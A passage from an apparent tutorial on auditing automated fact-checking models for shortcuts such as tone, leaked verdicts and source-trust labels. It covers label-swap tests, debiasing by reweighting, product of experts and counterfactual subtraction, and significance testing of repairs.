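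Morris and colleagues advise against asking annotators how similar two sentences are, because people may call them similar even when they differ by one crucial word. The six-level scale in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) has a separate level for sentences with the same topic but a different meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses human ratings to estimate how many changed labels come from rewrites that kept the meaning.

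Fact-checking allows a more direct check of whether a rewrite keeps the content. One annotator reads the claim with the original evidence, another reads it with the rewrite, and each gives a verdict and a confidence level. The builder keeps only the pairs on which they agree. This catches changes such as an added "reportedly", which weakens the evidence without changing the topic or most of the words.

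The grammar of the rewrites also needs checking, because a classifier may react to bad grammar, and the test would then no longer isolate tone. A grammar checker found that half of the rewrites from one of the programs Morris and colleagues studied had more errors than the originals.

### Find out how often verdicts change anyway

Some verdicts will change even if the edit is harmless. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical questions. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9 per cent of its answers, and paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed 14.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of gender bias.

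A test of tone therefore needs at least two comparisons:

1. Run the original text several times without changing it. This measures the randomness of the model's output.
2. Paraphrase the text in the same tone, changing about as many words as the tone edit does. This also measures the model's sensitivity to wording in general.

If 12 per cent of verdicts change after the tone edit and 9 per cent after the matched paraphrase, the estimated effect of tone is the difference, 3 points. To check whether that difference could be due to chance, the builder can draw a new sample of claims from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculate it. Yang and colleagues do this 1,000 times. If the difference is zero or negative in fewer than 5 per cent of the samples, chance is an unlikely explanation.

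Repeated runs also provide a useful measure of consistency. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, runs each input three times and reports the share of claims that receive the same verdict every time.

Counting flips misses changes that don't cross a decision threshold. If the probability of "false" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the verdict stays the same. Where the model provides probabilities, comparing them makes the test more sensitive. The direction of the change can be measured too, by making one version of each text more emotional and another calmer. A simple regression for this is

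Δᵢ = β × dᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the change in the probability of "false" for claim i, dᵢ is +1 for the emotional version and −1 for the calm one, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. A positive β means that emotional writing pushes the classifier towards "false". General sensitivity to wording would produce changes in both directions and a β near zero.

These comparisons can overturn a finding. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed a medical dataset that had seemed to show sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method can still detect real effects, as it did for gender bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

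*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* used a different control, which was to add "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a page. Compared with that control, a more objective tone, scientific references or technical language had no effect or made a paragraph less convincing to the models. Adding a line saying that the text was about the question made it considerably more convincing. Tone seems to have been a weaker cue than relevance for those models. But they were general-purpose language models from 2023, and a classifier trained on fact-checkers' verdicts has more opportunity to learn to associate tone with the label.

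### Remove style from the training data

Kelk and colleagues looked for stylistic shortcuts in such classifiers, using the PolitiFact and Snopes claims from MultiFC. Instead of testing one trained classifier on two versions of the evidence, they changed the texts and trained BERT again. Their main changes were:

- **Stopword removal:** delete very common words, such as "the" and "of".
- **Part-of-speech filtering:** keep only nouns, verbs and adjectives.
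- **Change of formality:** use a neural network to make the text more formal or more informal.
- **Emotion scores:** leave the text as it is, but also give the classifier a score for each of eight emotions in it. One version counts emotional words and the other adds up their intensity. "Suffering", for instance, adds 0.844 to the sadness score.

For each change, they compared a classifier that read both claim and evidence with an evidence-only one. They call the difference delta:

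delta = score with claim and evidence − score with evidence only

They interpret a positive delta as a sign that the classifier reasons about the claim and evidence together. The table gives their results on Snopes.

| Change | Macro-F1, evidence only | Macro-F1, both | Delta, macro-F1 | Delta, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.298 | 0.295 | −0.003 | +0.051 |
| Part-of-speech filtering | 0.294 | 0.340 | +0.046 | +0.014 |
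| Stopword removal | 0.261 | 0.304 | +0.043 | −0.002 |
| Both of these | 0.300 | 0.312 | +0.012 | −0.024 |
| More informal | 0.304 | 0.332 | +0.028 | +0.074 |
| More formal | 0.312 | 0.285 | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Emotion intensity added | 0.306 | 0.344 | +0.038 | −0.004 |
| Emotion counts added | 0.327 | 0.324 | −0.003 | +0.003 |

On PolitiFact, the macro-F1 delta was −0.038 with no method applied and stayed negative with every method tried. Combining part-of-speech filtering with stopword removal brought it closest to zero, at −0.003.

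### Why a positive delta need not show reasoning

Delta can rise because the evidence-only classifier gets worse. Removing stopwords on Snopes lowered the evidence-only score by 0.037 and raised the score with both texts by 0.009, so about 80 per cent of the rise in delta came from the loss of a cue. Most of the rise in the best PolitiFact result also came from such a loss, as the evidence-only score fell by 0.027 and the score with both texts rose by 0.008.

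Part-of-speech filtering on Snopes supports Kelk and colleagues better, because the evidence-only score hardly changed and the score with both texts rose by 0.045. But this filter removes adverbs, including "not", so "the council will not charge" and "the council will charge" can become identical. The standard English stopword list in NLTK, the software library the researchers used, also includes "not". Such filtering should make it harder for a classifier to compare claims with evidence, so the improvement more likely came from something else, such as combining a cue in the claim's wording with a separate cue in the snippets.

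The emotion scores are even harder to reconcile with Kelk and colleagues' interpretation. If emotional language is a shortcut, adding a measure of it should make the shortcut easier to use. Yet adding the intensity scores produced the highest macro-F1 in the table and one of the largest deltas. They take this as confirmation that the models rely on emotionally charged style, but they also treat the larger delta as a sign of reasoning, and the same result can't easily be evidence of both.

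Chance is another possible explanation, since the paper reports no repeated training runs. Part-of-speech filtering already removes most stopwords, so adding stopword removal should change little apart from deleting common verbs such as "is". Yet delta fell from 0.046 to 0.012. The conclusion also depends on the choice of score. By micro-F1, the claim already added 0.051 before any change to the text, and only 0.014 after part-of-speech filtering.

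Finally, some rewrites changed the meaning. In one headline, Melania Trump said that Native Americans upset about a pipeline should "go back to India". In the informal version, she said they "should travel to India", which loses the insult.

The experiments give reason to suspect that style matters, but they don't measure how much a particular classifier relies on it. Counting how often its verdict flips when test snippets are rewritten would measure that. The test with opposite claims is better than delta for checking whether a repair has made a classifier compare claims with evidence.

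### Swap the labels on the sources

Many systems attach a source label to each piece of evidence. A test can change the label without changing the text, so there is no rewritten text to check. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, September 2026) introduced a test of this kind, called TrustSwap.

The model receives a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its text, the name of the website and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a statement of whether it needs to search for more evidence. The test then works as follows:

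1. Record the model's three outputs for the original evidence.
2. Change every HIGH label to LOW and every LOW label to HIGH. Leave the other labels, the texts and the website names alone.
3. Run the model again and compare each output separately.

Su and colleagues took the labels first from their own ratings of about 150 websites, then from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, and finally from general rules for government and university sites. They applied the test to 984 claims from AVeriTeC, 400 from CONFACT (the dataset of conflicting sources) and 200 from SciFact.

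The researchers expect the model's verdict to depend on the text, and its confidence and requests for more search to depend on the labels. If every changed label goes from HIGH to LOW, the model should become less confident and ask for more search more often. If every changed label goes from LOW to HIGH, it should become more confident and ask less often. When both labels are present, the swap reverses which sources are more trusted, so the researchers don't predict whether confidence and search requests will rise or fall.

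Confidence and search each moved as expected in 49 of 50 comparisons. After reinforcement learning, for example, changing HIGH labels to LOW lowered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3's confidence by 7.3 points and raised the share of claims for which it requested more search by 6.7 points. The models therefore treated the labels as signs of reliability.

But the verdicts changed too. The flip rate covers only claims for which the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Su and colleagues divide the flips into reversals, between "supports" and "refutes", and abstention flips, to or from NEI. They used two prompts, a neutral one and one with instructions on how to treat the labels. The table shows the AVeriTeC results as percentages of the cases that met the 0.7 threshold. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

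| Model | Flips, neutral prompt | Of which reversals | Flips, prompt with rule | Of which reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6 | 1.2 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B with RL | 8.9 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5 | 4.2 | 15.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with RL | 15.0 | 2.6 | 22.6 | 2.3 |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 25.0 | 6.0 |

Across all three datasets and both prompts, the flip rate ranged from 3.8 to 22.6 per cent for the Qwen3 models and from 15.8 to 50.0 per cent for Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model. Veri-R1 ran with an unfamiliar prompt format, so its flip rates may not reflect its behaviour in its own system.

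Most of the flips were abstention flips. One claim was that the US immigration agency, ICE, had removed thousands of gang members, and the evidence was two figures from ice.gov, 5,396 and 5,872. The 4B model with RL answered "supports" with a confidence of 0.95 when the source was labelled HIGH, but answered NEI when the same source was labelled LOW.

### What the rule in the prompt did

The second prompt tells the model that the label is not a sign of truth and shouldn't flip the verdict. Adding this instruction raised the flip rate in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and Su and colleagues conclude that stating the rule doesn't help.

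But their prompt also says that if only low-trust sources support or refute the claim, the model should ask for more search "rather than committing to a definitive verdict". A model that answers NEI after the swap could be following that advice. For the 4B model with RL, abstention flips accounted for 18.6 of the 20.0 points, and reversals fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.4. Testing a prompt with the rule but without the advice would show whether the model can follow the rule.

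### How many flips come from the meaning of the label

Su and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word, which removes deliberate randomness, and they attribute every difference to the label change. This doesn't show that the model responded to the label's meaning, because some verdicts might have changed after any small edit, as with the medical questions. The test didn't include a comparison edit that kept the meaning, such as replacing "HIGH" with "GOOD".

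The two kinds of flip, moves to NEI and reversals, seem to have different causes. On AVeriTeC, the swap could change source labels for 943 claims, and 700 of these (74 per cent) had at least one HIGH source and no LOW one. For the 4B model with RL, this group accounted for 95 per cent of the moves to NEI, as one would expect if the model was reacting to less trusted sources. But it accounted for only 74 per cent of the reversals, which is what general sensitivity to small edits would produce. The comparison is rough, because the share of confident cases may differ between groups.

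The website names also complicate the swap. Afterwards, ice.gov has a LOW label, so a model that recognises it as a government site gets two conflicting signals. Invented website names would isolate the label. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the source differently, by having sources give conflicting but equally plausible facts, so that the message gives no reason to prefer one.

### How training can teach the shortcut

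The Qwen3 models with RL had been trained briefly with a method called GRPO. For each claim, the model wrote eight answers. Each answer earned a reward for the correct format, verdict and choice of evidence. The reward did not depend on source labels. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Of the 311 training claims, 211 came from CONFACT, and all 211 were refuted. Every claim with a LOW source had the verdict "refutes", while every supported or NEI claim had only HIGH sources. A model could therefore answer "refutes" whenever it saw a LOW label and always be right in training, earning the same reward as if it had used the evidence.

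After this training, the flip rate of the 8B model rose in all six combinations of dataset and prompt, by 1.9 to 6.8 points. With the neutral prompt on AVeriTeC, it rose from 10.5 to 15.0 per cent while accuracy fell only from 67.0 to 65.1 per cent, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would hardly have noticed. For the 4B model, the changes were small and went in both directions.

The correlation in the data only partly explains these results. If the 8B model had learned that LOW means "refutes", lowering the labels on supported claims should have caused more reversals. Instead, reversals on AVeriTeC fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent, while abstention flips rose from 6.3 to 12.5 per cent. The model also answered NEI more often overall, on 26 per cent of claims compared with 16 per cent before training. A small loss of trust can then change more of its verdicts to NEI, so the rise in abstention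 flips may partly reflect this general shift towards NEI. Training the same model on claims where LOW sources appear equally often with each verdict would separate the effect of the correlation from that of the general shift.

### Train on both versions of the labels

Su and colleagues propose a fix called trust-swap augmentation. Each training claim with a HIGH or LOW source appears twice, once with its original labels and once with them swapped, and keeps the same correct verdict. Supported claims then also appear with LOW sources, so the rule that LOW means "refutes" no longer always works. The reward doesn't constrain the model's confidence or searches, so both can still depend on the labels.

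The augmentation leaves one cue in place, because a claim with both HIGH and LOW sources still has both after the swap. Every such claim in the training data was refuted, so a model could still treat the mixture as a sign of "refutes". This may be why the repair had almost no effect on claims with mixed labels, where the flip rate fell by only 0.12 points.

The 4B results for AVeriTeC with the neutral prompt were as follows:

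| Measure (%) | RL only | RL with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 8.92 | 7.80 |
| Reversals | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| Abstention flips | 6.99 | 5.89 |
| Accuracy | 61.7 | 62.3 |

The flip rate fell significantly in four of the six settings, by 7 to 35 per cent of its earlier value. The labels still affected the model's confidence and searches about as strongly as before. When the researchers replaced every label with UNKNOWN, a change the model had not seen in training, the repair also lowered the flip rate, by 1.35 points.

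The gain is small in absolute terms, with flips falling from about 72 per run to 66. Reversals didn't improve. Of the 29 claims that flipped in at least four of five runs without augmentation, 23 flipped in every run with it. The 4B results with augmentation also come from only three training runs.

At 8B, the flip rate fell by 0.36 points, but the effect was not detectable, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 2.21 points to a rise of 1.33. That interval includes improvements larger than the one at 4B. The 8B model may also have had less opportunity to learn from the swapped examples, because Su and colleagues cut its learning rate to a quarter of the 4B value to keep training stable, and kept the same 25 steps. Reversals at 8B rose by 0.39 points, a small but statistically significant increase.

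They also tried rewarding the model for giving the correct verdict on both versions and penalising it when the two verdicts differed. Adding this to the augmentation at 4B lowered the flip rate slightly further, to 7.32 per cent, but weakened the link between labels and search. The combination also did worse than augmentation alone when the labels moved down by one step (HIGH to MEDIUM and MEDIUM to LOW), a change the model had not trained on.

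They also tried rewarding the model for making its confidence and search follow the labels. This seemed to reduce flips in trials with a single training run, but the effect disappeared with five runs.

### Should source reliability affect the verdict?

Su and colleagues argue that a model's verdict shouldn't change when only the source label does. The system attaches the label to the text, and the label may be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. The model can already express doubt by lowering its confidence or requesting more search, so they think a verdict based only on content loses no information.

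The opposing view is that a careful reader may withhold judgement if the only evidence comes from websites that often invent stories. Su and colleagues accept that this is defensible, so they report reversals and abstentions separately.

Under the neutral prompt, the model has to judge only whether the evidence supports the claim, so even switching its verdict to "not enough information" (NEI) after a label change is a mistake. The source's reliability would be relevant if the model had to judge whether the claim is true.

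A LOW source label can justify abstaining more easily than reversing the verdict. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false before the search, and that one source, right with probability r, says it is true. The probability that the claim is true is then r. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, "supports" is a reasonable verdict. If it is right 55 per cent of the time, NEI is reasonable. "Refutes" would be the better verdict only if the source were wrong more often than right, and a LOW label normally means only that a source is a poor guide.

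The first of two exceptions is a claim that was unlikely from the start. If its prior probability is 20 per cent, a supporting source that is right 90 per cent of the time raises this to 69 per cent, but one that is right 60 per cent of the time raises it only to 27 per cent. Rejecting the claim in the second case would be sensible because of its low prior, even though the evidence doesn't refute it. A system meant to base its verdicts on its evidence should still answer NEI.

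The second exception is conflicting evidence. Suppose that a source that is right 80 per cent of the time supports the claim and an independent one that is right 60 per cent of the time opposes it. Starting from even odds, the odds in favour are

(0.8/0.2) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.7 to 1

or 73 per cent. If the two sources exchange reliabilities, the probability falls to 27 per cent. A reversal is then the right response to the question of whether the claim is true.

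Su and colleagues point out that most reversals by their 4B model with RL occurred where every HIGH source became LOW, and say that no weighing of reliability could explain them. But these cases can also include MEDIUM sources, whose labels the swap doesn't change. If a HIGH source supports a claim and a MEDIUM source opposes it, the swap makes the opposing source the more trusted one. To show that a reversal is unjustified, the test needs claims on which all the evidence agrees.

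In one of the paper's examples, the claim was that social distancing was not practised at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis, and the available evidence indicated that it was. The 4B model with RL first wrongly answered "supports". When the label on a Facebook source changed from LOW to HIGH, it correctly answered "refutes", with the same confidence of 0.95. Greater trust in one source could justify more confidence in "refutes", but the evidence had never justified "supports". The reversal therefore exposed a fault in how the model read the text, even though it corrected the verdict.

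Language models differ widely in how much weight they give to a source's reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. When the researchers swapped these records, GPT-6 Sol always changed its choice to follow the better source, while Qwen3.8-27B showed no net change. Both models could identify the source with the better record at least 99 per cent of the time.

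Zhang and colleagues don't treat either response as correct. By the standard that Su and colleagues set for verdicts, GPT-6 Sol would fail this test and Qwen3.8-27B would pass. Yet if the records are a fair guide, ignoring them would be a poor way to decide what is true, because the source that is right half the time contributes no evidence and the other has a 7 in 8 chance of being right.

A builder can also use the prompt to change how much weight a model gives to reliability. With the original prompt, swapping the records changed a net 1.0 per cent of Qwen3.5-27B's choices. This rose to 25.6 per cent when the prompt restated the facts about each source, and to 64.4 per cent when it organised those facts and added a rule for weighing them. Irrelevant text of the same length did not have this effect. The smallest of the three models tested, with 9 billion parameters, hardly responded to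 the records under any prompt, so a builder has to test the rule on the model that will use it.

Leaving the model to judge sources is risky. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which summarises recent work, models did little better than chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones in a large test, and relied about twice as much on popularity as on reliability. They also preferred institutions to individuals and social media, but only until a less credible source had repeated its claim several times.

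It is probably safest to ask the two questions separately. The model first classifies each text as supporting or refuting the claim, without seeing any source labels. In a second step, the system uses the sources to decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish a verdict. In the ICE example, it could report that the evidence supports the claim but comes only from a source with a LOW rating. With NEI alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the search had found poor evidence or none. The first step should give the same answer whatever the labels are, so any flip there is an error. In the second step, a builder can allow the verdict to change to NEI when trust in the source falls, and check whether conflicting evidence explains each reversal.

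## Retrain the model and repeat the checks

Once a check has found a shortcut, the builder can filter leaked verdicts and late pages out of what the model reads, or change how it learns. Filters miss some leaks and can't remove cues in the wording of the claim, so researchers have also looked for ways to train a model to rely less on cues that stay in the data.

Researchers have mainly tried giving less weight to examples that a model can solve from the cue alone, adding examples in which the cue is misleading, and subtracting the cue's effect from the prediction. Any of these can lower the score on ordinary test data, where the cue still works, so a builder who looks only at overall accuracy may reject a successful repair.

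### Reweight examples with giveaway phrases

This research began with the FEVER dataset. Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without the evidence, and it got 61.7 per cent of verdicts right. Always giving the same verdict would have scored 33.3 per cent. A leading system that also read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

Much of this came from how annotators wrote the false claims, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83 per cent of the uses of "did not" and 88 per cent of the uses of "failed to" were in refuted claims. General knowledge explained less of it. A simpler claim-only classifier scored 57.3 per cent with pretrained word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world, and 54.1 per cent with random ones.

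The researchers responded with the paired test set that includes the Tim Roth claims, and with a way to reweight the training data. For each phrase w and label y, they measured the bias

b(w, y) = (total weight of claims with phrase w and label y) / (total weight of claims with phrase w)

Suppose a phrase appears in 80 refuted claims and 20 supported ones. If every claim has a weight of 1, the phrase's bias towards "refuted" is 80/100, or 0.8. Raising the weight of the supported claims to 4 makes it 80/160, or 0.5. A claim contains many phrases, so a program computes weights that reduce every phrase's largest bias towards any label at once, with a penalty for extreme weights. Training then multiplies each claim's loss by its weight.

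After reweighting, the figure for "did not" fell from 83 to 35 per cent, close to the one-third expected with three labels. BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3 to 61.6 per cent on the newly written pairs but fell from 86.2 to 84.6 per cent on ordinary FEVER data. When Schuster and colleagues later repeated the experiment with five random starts, the gain on the pairs remained, but the loss on ordinary data disappeared.

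### Discount examples that a second model can solve

Counting phrases finds only cues that consist of particular words. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, instead trained a claim-only model alongside the main one. In their product-of-experts method, the two models' probabilities for each label are multiplied together and rescaled to add up to one:

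p(y) ∝ p_main(y | c, e) × p_claim(y | c)

The main model's loss depends on this combined prediction. Suppose there are two labels, the claim-only model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9, and the main model is undecided. The combined probability of "refuted" is then 0.9. If "refuted" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the main model learns little from the example. If "supported" is correct, the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. Ordinary training would give a loss of 0.69 in both cases. The main model therefore learns mostly from claims whose wording is misleading. After training, the builder discards the claim-only model.

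Their other method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − p_claim(y))², where y is the correct label. In the example, this factor is 0.01 if "refuted" is correct and 0.81 if "supported" is.

Both methods need a second model whose only input is the suspected cue. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids having to specify the cue by using a small, weak model that takes the same input as the main one, on the assumption that such a model will mostly learn shortcuts. The table compares accuracy on the paired test and on ordinary FEVER data.

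| Method | Pairs, before | Pairs, after | Ordinary data, before | Ordinary data, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted phrases, five runs | 57.46 | 61.62 | 85.85 | 85.95 |
| Debiased focal loss | 56.49 | 64.02 | 85.99 | 83.07 |
| Product of experts, claim-only model | 56.49 | 66.25 | 85.99 | 86.46 |
| Product of experts, weak model | 55.13 | 59.95 | 85.61 | 81.97 |

Training with a product of experts and a claim-only model raised the score on the pairs by almost 10 points without lowering it on ordinary data, but the retrained model still got a third of the pairs wrong. Using the weak model led to a smaller gain on the pairs and a loss of nearly 4 points on ordinary data, perhaps because some of the examples the weak model solved were easy even without a shortcut.

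The second model can capture other cues. *Generalizing to the Future* (2022) gives it only the names and other entities in a news story, so that the main model relies less on who or what the story is about. For a fact-checker that reads search results, the evidence-only model is the obvious choice. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also describe a version that multiplies in the predictions of several such models, so a builder could use a claim-only and an evidence-only model together.

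### Add examples that break the pattern

*CrossAug* (2021) describes a way to write counterexamples automatically. Suppose the claim is "Millbrook council will charge for feeding ducks" and the evidence is "Feeding ducks will cost £50". A program changes the claim to "Millbrook council will not charge for feeding ducks" and the evidence to "Feeding ducks will cost nothing". The program pairs each claim with its own evidence as a supported example and with the other evidence as a refuted one, so neither the claim nor the evidence reveals the label on its own.

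This method scored 3.6 per cent higher on FEVER's paired test than the best earlier method that adjusts the training loss. The test has the same crossed structure as the added examples, so some of that gain is unsurprising. The method also improved results on other fact-checking datasets.

Search results are harder to rewrite because several of the ten snippets may state the same fact, and the program has to change them all consistently. Edits such as swapping source labels or deleting the decisive sentence are easier, and models have been trained on examples of both.

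### Subtract what the claim alone predicts

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, leave the training data and their weights alone. They train one model on the claim and evidence and another on the claim only, then subtract the second prediction from the first:

O_u = O_c,e − α × O_c

O_c,e and O_c are the two models' scores for each label, and α sets how much to subtract. The verdict is the label with the highest remaining score.

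One of their examples is the claim that the television series *Shadowhunters* did not begin its second season in March 2016. The evidence says that the season premiered on 2 January 2017, so the claim is supported, but "did not" points to "refuted". With invented probabilities and α = 1, the calculation might look like this:

| Prediction | Supported | Refuted | NEI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and evidence | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
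| Claim only | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Difference | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.00 |

The first model wrongly answers "refuted", and the subtraction corrects the verdict to "supported". With these numbers, any α above about 0.14 would do the same.

Subtracting too much can make a correct verdict wrong. FEVER also includes the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, which is labelled "refuted". Suppose the claim-only probabilities are the same as before, and the full model gives 0.25 for "supported", 0.70 for "refuted" and 0.05 for NEI. With α = 1, the scores become 0.15, −0.10 and −0.05, so the verdict changes to "supported". With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.00, and the verdict stays correct. Both claims get the correct verdict for any α between about 0.14 and 0.64.

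A builder shouldn't choose α on ordinary validation data, because the cue works there and the best value may be close to zero. For this reason, the paired data from Schuster and colleagues now come in two parts, with 708 pairs for tuning and 712 for testing. The scores are no longer probabilities after subtraction, so any confidence thresholds need resetting.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), the method raised BERT's accuracy by around 10 points on supported and refuted claims written to mislead classifiers. But Xu and colleagues assume that the evidence contains no obvious cue to the label. That assumption is reasonable for FEVER's Wikipedia sentences. It is wrong for search results, because evidence-only models can often predict the verdict from them.

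### Apply these methods to search results

*Bias Mitigation for Evidence-aware Fake News Detection by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes a subtraction method for models that read retrieved evidence. The model trains in the usual way. At test time, it makes one prediction from the claim with its real evidence and another with altered evidence, and the final scores are the difference between the two. Wu, Liu and colleagues apply this method in the accompanying code, *CF-FEND* (2022), to BERT and to MAC, an attention-based fact-checking model, using claims from Snopes and PolitiFact. They conclude that it works on debiased test data.

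The effect that the subtraction removes depends on how the evidence is altered. If the altered evidence carries no information, the second prediction mainly reflects the wording of the claim. Subtracting it would then not remove the effect of a verdict copied from the real evidence.

Three of the method's four authors also worked on a later comparison on shifted data, *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). It used the claims and snippets that Hansen's group had collected, with the labels merged into "true" and "false". It tested models on the website they had not trained on, and on topics from the training website that were absent from the training data.

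They also introduced a method of their own, called dual adversarial learning. Two small networks try to predict the label, one from the main model's internal representation of the claim and the other from its representation of the evidence. The main model trains to get the verdict right while making both networks fail:

L = L_main − αL_claim − βL_evidence

The three terms on the right are the losses of the main model and of the two small networks. Training alternates between improving the small networks and improving the main model against them.

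The table shows macro-F1 averaged over four model designs, calculated from the published scores, which are themselves averages over five random starts.

| Training method | Snopes to PolitiFact | PolitiFact to Snopes | New topics, PolitiFact | New topics, Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.530 | 0.548 | 0.603 | 0.622 |
| Reweighted phrases | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.609 | 0.627 |
| Product of experts | 0.544 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.642 |
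| 2022 subtraction method | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.615 | 0.634 |
| Dual adversarial learning | 0.568 | 0.576 | 0.644 | 0.664 |

The 2022 method improved the average by only about 1 point and lowered macro-F1 in two of the 16 combinations of model and test. Liu and colleagues suggest that it removed too much. Their own method gained 3 to 4 points. When moved from Snopes to PolitiFact, it scored 0.568 with both the claim-side and evidence-side networks, 0.556 with only the claim-side network and 0.551 with only the evidence-side one, so each seems to contribute.

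All the scores on a new website remain low. A coin toss would get a macro-F1 of about 0.5 on a two-label task, or slightly less if one label is more common. On Snopes, the models trained with dual adversarial learning averaged a micro-F1 of 0.659, while always answering "false" would score at least 0.643, and more once the "mostly false" claims are included.

Better transfer also doesn't show that the model compares the claim with the evidence, because the search results can still contain other sites' verdicts. The word "hoax" means the same on Snopes as on PolitiFact, so a model that relies on it may transfer well. The tests for copied verdicts are still necessary after this kind of training.

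*Causal-GATNet* (2025) also takes the difference between two predictions, one made with all the evidence and one with "bias-inducing evidence" blocked. It combines this difference with information about each source's credibility, and reports better accuracy and less bias than ordinary BERT and MAC models. Source credibility is another possible shortcut, so anyone who adopts this design should also run the test that swaps source labels.

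### What retraining can miss or remove

Most of these methods work only against a cue that somebody has identified or that a second model has learned. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that they need to know the possible shortcuts in advance. The two small networks in dual adversarial learning each take an average of word vectors as input, so they may miss a cue that depends on word order or on the number of snippets. The survey of attacks found defences against only 10 of 38 kinds of misleading claim.

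The second model can also be wrong about which examples are easy. Xu and colleagues warn that its predictions may be inaccurate and unstable during training, causing the main model to discount examples that contain no shortcut.

*Causal Walk* (2024) applies a different technique, front-door adjustment, to claims that need several pieces of evidence. Front-door adjustment doesn't require measuring the hidden cause of a false correlation, but the input must affect the outcome only through an observable intermediate step, which is hard to verify in a neural network.

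Removing one cue can lead the model to rely on another, as happened when Qiu and colleagues replaced empty evidence with unrelated text. Reweighting phrases doesn't change the tone of the snippets, and filtering out leaked verdicts can make the length of the evidence a cue.

A repair can also make the model worse at using good evidence. The sentence "The council denies that it will charge for feeding ducks" helps an evidence-only model predict "false", because false claims are denied more often. A careful reader would use the same sentence as evidence. A method that stops the model from predicting the label from the evidence alone may weaken its response to denials in general. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues make the same objection to removing features from a sentence's representation, and note that an earlier method of this kind did worse on a test without the usual giveaways.

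### A before-and-after audit

The figures in this example are invented. A builder finds that a fact-checker copies verdicts and retrains it with an evidence-only model in a product of experts. The builder then runs the old and new versions on the same 1,000 claims and saved search results. Of these claims, 600 have leaked evidence.

| Claims | Number | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
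| With leaked evidence | 600 | 480 (80%) | 426 (71%) |
| Without leaked evidence | 400 | 240 (60%) | 254 (63.5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 680 (68%) |

Accuracy rose by 3.5 points on the claims without leaked evidence, the group that best represents new claims, although overall accuracy fell by 4 points. Before accepting the repair, the builder has to check whether chance could explain the rise.

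Both versions judged the same claims, so the builder can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the verdicts that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. For the 400 claims without leaked evidence, the counts are:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 214 | 26 |
| Wrong before | 40 | 120 |

Retraining corrected 40 verdicts and spoiled 26. If it had no real effect on accuracy, each of these 66 changes would be equally likely to go either way. Without a continuity correction, an adjustment for small counts, the test statistic is

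χ² = (40 − 26)² / (40 + 26) = 14² / 66 ≈ 2.97

which gives a p-value of about 0.085. A difference at least this large would occur about 8.5 per cent of the time by chance. That is above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the gain is not established. The continuity correction would raise p to about 0.11.

The result doesn't show that the repair failed either. An approximate 95 per cent interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.5 percentage points to a gain of 7.5. A new test of 800 such claims with the same proportions, 80 verdicts corrected and 52 spoiled, would give a p of about 0.015. The builder should set the size of that test in advance, because adding claims until p falls below 0.05 makes a false success more likely.

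The fall on claims with leaked evidence is well established. The table doesn't give the number of those verdicts that changed, but at most 120 changed from wrong to right and 174 from right to wrong. Even with those maximums, the statistic would be 54²/294, or 9.9, with p at about 0.002. The fall could mean that the model copies less, or that retraining made it worse at reading evidence in general. To find out, the builder can delete the stated verdicts from the leaked pages, keep the facts, and run both versions again. If the new version copies less, it should lose less accuracy than the old one when the verdicts are deleted.

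McNemar's test compares two trained models rather than the methods used to train them. Training from another random start could produce a different result, so the builder should train each version several times. The test also treats claims as independent, but ten versions of the same rumour are not independent. For claims like these, it is better to resample whole rumours and recalculate the difference each time.

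Usmanova and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting a difference as significant only if the two systems' 95 per cent intervals don't overlap. This is a cautious way to compare many systems, but it ignores that the verdicts are paired, and two versions can differ reliably even when their separate intervals overlap.

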